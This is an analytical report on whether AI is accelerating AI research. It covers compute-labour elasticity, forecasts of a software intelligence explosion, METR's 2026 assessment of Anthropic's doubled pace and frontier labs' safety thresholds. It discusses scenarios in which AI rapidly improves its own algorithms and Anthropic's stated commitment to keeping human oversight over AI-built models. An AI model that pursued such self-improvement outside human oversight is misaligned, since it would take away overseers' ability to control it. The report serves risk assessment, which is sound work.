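The formula so far assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use *σ*% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Flour and ovens are complements in a bakery, because past some point more flour does not produce more bread without more ovens.

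To allow for different elasticities, economists replace *L*^*w* × *X*^(1−*w*) with a more general formula:

F = (γ × X^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

*F* is the combined research input, *γ* is the weight on compute, and *ρ* is another way to express the elasticity. As *ρ* approaches 0, *σ* approaches 1 and the formula becomes the earlier one. If *ρ* is negative and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up research by at most a factor of *γ*^(1/*ρ*). In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this ceiling to explain the dispute. The table gives both inputs equal weight and ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

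| *σ* | *ρ* | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | Labour needed for a threefold speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | Impossible | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 42 times | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 22 times | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 12 times | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 10 times | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 9 times | None |

The elasticity modestly changes what ten times as much labour achieves, but greatly changes the ceiling. A low elasticity would raise the uplift in Cotra's calculation from 9 to 22 or higher. The elasticity matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

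### The case for a bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that such an explosion is unlikely because research needs data from experiments as well as thought. Among the areas of software they examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They think this suggests that experiments matter, but acknowledge that it doesn't show how well thought could replace experiments.

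If research labour and compute are complements, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until researchers run short of compute. Further progress then requires making and installing more chips, which AI could speed up only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain. Erdil and Barnett use as a guide an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say that value would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

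Erdil and Barnett also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the work without a dramatic acceleration. That was a reasonable point in 2025, but it is less convincing now that METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. Their comparison with factories is weaker still, and they acknowledge that their evidence is poor. People who work on AI give the comparison some support, though. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue.

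Anson Ho makes a different argument, about training compute, in Epoch AI's guide to software progress. Methods such as the transformer save more compute as training runs grow, so much of the measured gain in efficiency would stop if training runs stopped growing, no matter how many experiments a laboratory ran. Some ideas also look good in small tests but fail in large ones, while others, such as training models to reason, would probably have been useless on a model as small as GPT-2.

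Ho's argument applies less well to better data, which may help at any scale. He also thinks older studies underestimated how fast efficiency improves, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. On balance he leans against one and gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds inference compute to the list of possible bottlenecks, since the agents need chips too.

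### The case against a bottleneck

Davidson accepts that compute may eventually limit progress but thinks economic estimates exaggerate how soon. Most of these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one.

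Companies can also reorganise to suit their new mix of inputs. Elasticity estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find ways to use plentiful labour. People might take years to do this, but Davidson suggests fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half the experts' chip time, which is some evidence for such savings.

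More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which better algorithms do not increase. Davidson answers that this number has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and that progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck.

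This is perhaps his best argument, though growth in staff and in smaller experiments could have hidden such a slowdown. His claim that a ceiling below ten is implausible is based on conversations and judgement. He concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute limits progress only late in an explosion.

The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, a range that includes Ho's estimate of 15%. He also says he may not disagree with Erdil and Barnett about the outcome. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments can replace large ones.

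### An estimate from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies instead of using an estimate from factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and for each estimated headcount, wages, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

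Compute per employee rose by a larger proportion than relative prices changed, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. By this estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is possible if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute for its largest models. A FLOP became much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so much that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless shifted spending away from staff, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity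 of zero means that labour cannot replace experiments at all. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The second result is less robust than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

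The first result is also uncertain, because calculating compute prices another way gave an elasticity of 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. Neither estimate can settle the debate, but together they show that the answer depends on how large experiments need to be. Cheap labour speeds up progress a lot if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but much less if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

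A laboratory could test this directly by giving some teams less experiment compute and comparing what they discover. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments on the question in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### Indicators as inputs to forecasts

Forecasters need a rule for inferring the pace of progress from an indicator, but they often leave it implicit. METR (2025) made it explicit in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten generalists with strong forecasting records estimated how likely the rate of progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI R&D tasks by 2027.

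The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built the rule into a computer model that simulates growth in effective compute. The model uses indicators to set the capability at which AI will automate parts of the research. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before full automation. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised time horizons and results from three new models.

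By August, the group preferred coding uplift to time horizons because nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to full automation. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) would double every five months until uplift reached 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the gain about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so by this simple extrapolation uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028.

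#### The November surprise

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR had estimated a twofold acceleration and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, and 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%.

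The forecasters then predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

| Indicator or method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
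|---|---|
| Research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

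The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several rows draw on Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of the company. An error in either could shift several forecasts in the same direction. Davidson's model also assumes that an explosion will happen, so it can't be evidence that one will.

The last row is the most sensitive to how the model works. It uses only the rare simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November, and selecting such extreme runs would not correct an error in the model's structure. In the median selected run, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

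The outcome's 4% chance could also mean that the estimate is wrong rather than the model. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure was 1.3 and AI caused the same 80%, AI's part would be only about 1.2, which the forecasters already used for May. But if 1.7 is roughly right, the model links automation to speed incorrectly. The forecasters had lengthened their forecasts in December 2025 because they expected little acceleration before full automation, which the new estimate contradicts. They looked for the exact cause but reached no firm conclusion.

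Tadepalli thinks they changed their minds too quickly. The uplift of 1.3 inferred from OpenAI's survey would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Google DeepMind has also closed much of the gap in public models, which is surprising if better internal AI now determines who leads. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, but METR's evidence concerns AI research, so it can't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would master fields where data are harder to collect.

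How closely reality matches the original *AI 2027* scenario also depends on the indicator. Lifland and colleagues find that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario in AI-driven acceleration. Naam compares the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time, and finds that the scenario's figure is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. If both comparisons are right, AI can speed up research considerably while still failing at most long tasks, and time horizons are a poor guide to when an acceleration will begin.

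## Combining the indicators: the 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR could not establish both the speed-up and its cause from any single indicator, so it combined several kinds of evidence, most of it from inside the company. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts because of this estimate.

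### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

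Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free tokens.

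Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that had best informed METR's conclusions. METR retained the right to disclose where this happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe even in outline without revealing their contents. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

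### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's slope since October 2025 with its slope before then.

| Analysis | Present pace divided by earlier pace |
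|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Calculating the 80% share on a logarithmic scale instead gives 1.7, the figure the forecasters used.

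The public case that AI is the main cause comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic's index has risen faster since October 2025 than before.
2. The faster rise reflects better models, not training aimed at the tests.
3. Training compute did not start to grow faster.
4. Hiring and new training methods do not account for most of the rise.
5. AI's help with research therefore accounts for most of it.

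An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out a possible explanation, so it helps that METR also heard how AI might have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR treated the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported in informal polls as very loose evidence.

### How much the slope changed

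dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment that redraws METR's chart in several ways, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. At a ratio of 1.9, the earlier trend was about 15. The 95% interval allows for noise in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of these fit the data about equally well. Every version shows some acceleration, but at 1.1 it would hardly matter.

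The estimate has also changed as new models arrived. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The ratio was about 1.7 in the system card for one of the company's smaller Haiku models, and Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

Because the ratio divides the new pace by the old one, Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it is. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45.

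This may be part of why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the later rise is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then be inflated, and 1.4 would be too low. Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't treat 1.9 as more reliable than 1.4.

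METR did avoid one serious error by dating models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. With release dates, a company that only shortened its checks before release could seem to be progressing faster. Suppose two models that differ by 10 points become available inside a company six months apart, and the company releases the first after four months of further checks and the second after one. The release dates are three months apart and give a slope of 40 points a year, twice the 20 points a year given by the internal dates.

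### Better models or better test scores

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Models are less likely to have seen the answers to internal benchmarks. But if a company uses its own benchmarks to decide which training methods to keep, its models will tend to improve most on those benchmarks.

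Tuning that adds the same amount each year does not create an acceleration. If it added 2 points a year both before and after October 2025, the true slopes would be 13 and 27 points a year, and their ratio would be slightly higher than the published one. Tuning could explain the change only if it increased. For example, if it added nothing before October 2025 and 7 points a year after, true progress would have risen from 15 to 22 points a year, a ratio of about 1.5.

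Readers can't tell whether this happened, because they can't see how scores changed on each benchmark. METR saw pretraining metrics, which would be harder to improve by training for the tests, but it could not publish them. It also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Naam found that the length of real research tasks AI completes at OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmarks would predict. That finding concerns another company, but it is a reason to take METR's restriction seriously. Even if the rise in AECI is genuine, it may be weak evidence of Anthropic's ability to choose a research direction.

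### Compute and people

METR's firmest statement about causes is that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa both report that METR was confident of this. The statement rests on internal data, so outsiders must take it on trust, but anyone with the figures could check it fairly easily.

Experiment compute is a separate input. In Greenblatt's model, doubling it would by itself produce about a quarter of the extra speed METR found. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew well beyond its old trend, it could explain part of the extra speed even if training compute were ruled out. METR saw compute figures for each area of the company's work and may have been able to rule out experiment compute as well.

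Some of Anthropic's researchers also credit hiring. Of the eleven quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But a company that has always grown quickly does not speed up its progress by continuing to grow at the same rate. Suppose Anthropic has 1.5 times as many researchers as its old trend predicts, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute multipliers used to supply half of all progress. The multipliers would then grow 1.22 times as fast (the square root of 1.5), and overall progress would be only 1.11 times as fast. Unusually good hires would add to this, but hiring on a plausible scale could explain only a tenth or two of a doubling in the rate of progress.

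New training methods are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. One researcher's preferred explanation appears in the assessment only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

The index's straight line since late 2025 is hard to explain. If something other than AI raised the pace then and kept working, AI's growing help should have raised it further, and the index should show a second break. If the first cause faded, AI must have replaced it at about the right rate to keep the line straight. dprkay suggests instead that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The scores are too noisy to rule this out, and it would fit METR's view of the causes better than a single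 straight line does.

### Reinforcement learning, one year later

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, contains what is probably the best objection to METR's reading. The pseudonymous writer looked at each company's models separately and found that the public index's slope doubled in 2024 because the slope for OpenAI's models did. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning, and soon held most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, just as suddenly, and the change is visible in public scores without AECI.

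Hardly anyone credits coding agents with the 2024 doubling in pace, because the agents of that time were too weak. If Anthropic's pace rose in the same way a year later, the same cause could explain it. nostalgebraist adds that each company sped up once, at a different time, and that the industry's best models did not speed up twice to reach four times the original pace.

popst suspected in an earlier comment on the Alignment Forum that the acceleration was temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive training methods from very low starting points. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, turned this idea into a prediction that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute.

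That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time still meant roughly tenfold growth in time horizons a year. This is weaker evidence for AI's role than it seems, because the public index kept its faster pace from late 2024 to the summer of 2026. Whatever caused the 2024 break can evidently last well over a year, so the fact that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a single year is not evidence against the same cause.

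Two other facts do count against the objection. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the objection also requires that reinforcement learning became large enough to change the trend only eight months later. METR still found a ratio of 1.4 when it included all developers' models. The baseline for that comparison already includes OpenAI's 2024 acceleration, so the ratio suggests that progress at the frontier sped up again, though by less than a factor of two and with a wide margin of error.

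Testing this reading would require figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute each area used, which METR had. METR partly agrees with the reading, since it thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what kept the pace high through October 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

### One large jump

The acceleration could also come from a single jump. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier leading models. At the old pace of roughly 14 to 15 points a year, that is about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above the same trend line. Mythos was a new and more capable class of model, and a company can introduce one without its research having sped up.

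If there was a jump, every later model should stay the same distance above the old trend, but if the slope changed, the distance should keep growing. The table shows this distance for a hypothetical company whose old trend was 15 points a year.

| Time since the change | Jump of 6 points, old slope | Jump of 6 points, slope 1.63 times as steep | No jump, slope 1.9 times as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
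| At once | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months | 6 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| 24 months | 6 | 24.9 | 27 |

Mowshowitz thinks one could argue for the first column using only the public models. The unreleased models rule it out, because they are too far above the old line for a jump alone to explain. They are much less useful for distinguishing the second column from the third, because after a year the two columns differ by about two points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

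The slope of 1.63 in the middle column comes from dprkay, who fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line. Delaying the change in slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to use Mythos, raises the estimate to 1.69. METR's chart is thus consistent with a lasting acceleration below 2 plus a one-off gain. Separating the two matters for forecasts because a one-off gain does not repeat.

dprkay also tried leaving the Mythos models out altogether, and the remaining models rose even faster, at almost 35 points a year. The acceleration therefore does not depend on counting Mythos. It may still depend on having Mythos, since Anthropic could distil the larger models into its smaller ones, whose rapid gains would then end once they had caught up.

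### What outsiders can check

| Premise | What readers can check | What only METR and Anthropic have seen |
|---|---|---|
| The index rose faster | The index scores in METR's chart, and other ways of fitting them | Results on each internal benchmark |
| The rise reflects capability | Public models' scores on public tests | Pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics |
| Training compute did not speed up | Very little | Compute figures for each area of work |
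| Other causes explain less than half | Some interview quotations | The redacted non-AI factor and METR's reasons for the 80% |

Readers can test only the first premise well, and several did so within days. For the last two, they depend on METR's judgment, which METR itself considered far from ideal. That judgment has some credibility because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, its team had also not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so they were not confirming what they already believed.

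But a careful team can still misread data that nobody else can examine, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot evaluate METR's claim that it found none that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next year.

One alternative to publishing everything is to have a second evaluator see the same figures in confidence and estimate AI's share before reading METR's estimate. The public would learn more from agreement between the two than from another chart of index scores. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

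### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research, rather than compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

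Anthropic can meet the threshold before any index shows a doubling, because an expected doubling is enough. The fastest sustained rate is a high baseline, so if Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025 was below its earlier best, METR's ratio of about 2 overstates how close the company is to the threshold. However, the word "plausible" in the threshold requires less confidence about causes than METR's guess of 80% implies.

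The assessment also depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling. METR's central estimates of AI's own contribution are a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. If the policy required AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be about 2.3 times the old rate.

#### From "not yet" to "met"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had by mid-July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, found the company less confident in this rating than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

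METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still wrote "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa adds that METR used that version to calculate that one leading indicator put the speed-up at 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

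METR was right about this, because none of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The later estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is nearly 40%, even before allowing for the choice of models or benchmarks. An early warning triggered only when the central estimate crosses the threshold will often come too late.

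METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review assessed the pace of progress separately from the danger posed by the models. In May, when reviewing the previous risk report, METR had asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators.

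Anthropic's position then changed within days. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) dates the filing to 2 November. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

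Anthropic filed another amendment on 10 November, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. The company had now determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model and the amendment covers the company's research as a whole.

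The determination also affects investors and the debate over slowing AI down. In the first November filing, Anthropic told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control. A company's statements about its progress can't replace outside measurement, because it has a reason to advertise fast progress when it is about to sell shares and to report slow progress when it faces stricter safeguards.

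### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies revise these thresholds often. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in April, May and July 2026. The thresholds below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it helps produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024.

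Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches the first when developers' use of it substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

| Threshold | Indicator most likely to trigger it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
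| Anthropic: doubled progress, plausibly due to AI | Slope of a capability index, or a forecast of it | Choosing the baseline and separating causes |
| OpenAI High: an engineer for every researcher | Labour uplift, success on delegated tasks | Agents and engineers fail at different things |
| OpenAI Critical: five times the pace of 2024 | Slope of a capability index | Several months of data, and an uneven baseline |
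| OpenAI Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Tests of research judgment | No reliable test for choosing research problems |
| Google DeepMind: substantial acceleration | Slope of a capability index, with evidence of the cause | No stated number |
| Google DeepMind: automation of any team | A trial in which agents take over a team's work | Benchmarks can rule it out but not confirm it |

OpenAI's High level is the only one of the six that depends mainly on labour uplift, and it is harder to apply than it looks. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. A good engineer would finish far more, but a researcher can run several agents at once and have them try again overnight. Tadepalli's method implies an uplift of about 1.3 for OpenAI, but this is inconclusive because it leaves out gains that researchers had already made with older models.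 The level could also be met at an uplift well below 2, because giving each researcher an assistant adds less than doubling everyone's speed.

The baseline for OpenAI's fivefold test depends on the period chosen, because the public index changed slope in mid-2024. Five times the earlier slope would be about 42 points a year, and five times the later slope about 78. The public frontier now rises by about 15 points a year, so OpenAI would need nearly three times the current public pace to reach even the lower figure. Anthropic could therefore be well past its own threshold while a company with the same rate of progress was far from OpenAI's Critical level.

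Google DeepMind's first level, by contrast, sets no numerical threshold, so a ratio of 1.4 might count as substantial as easily as one of 1.9. Someone would still have to show that AI caused the acceleration, which would take the same kind of internal evidence that METR needed at Anthropic.
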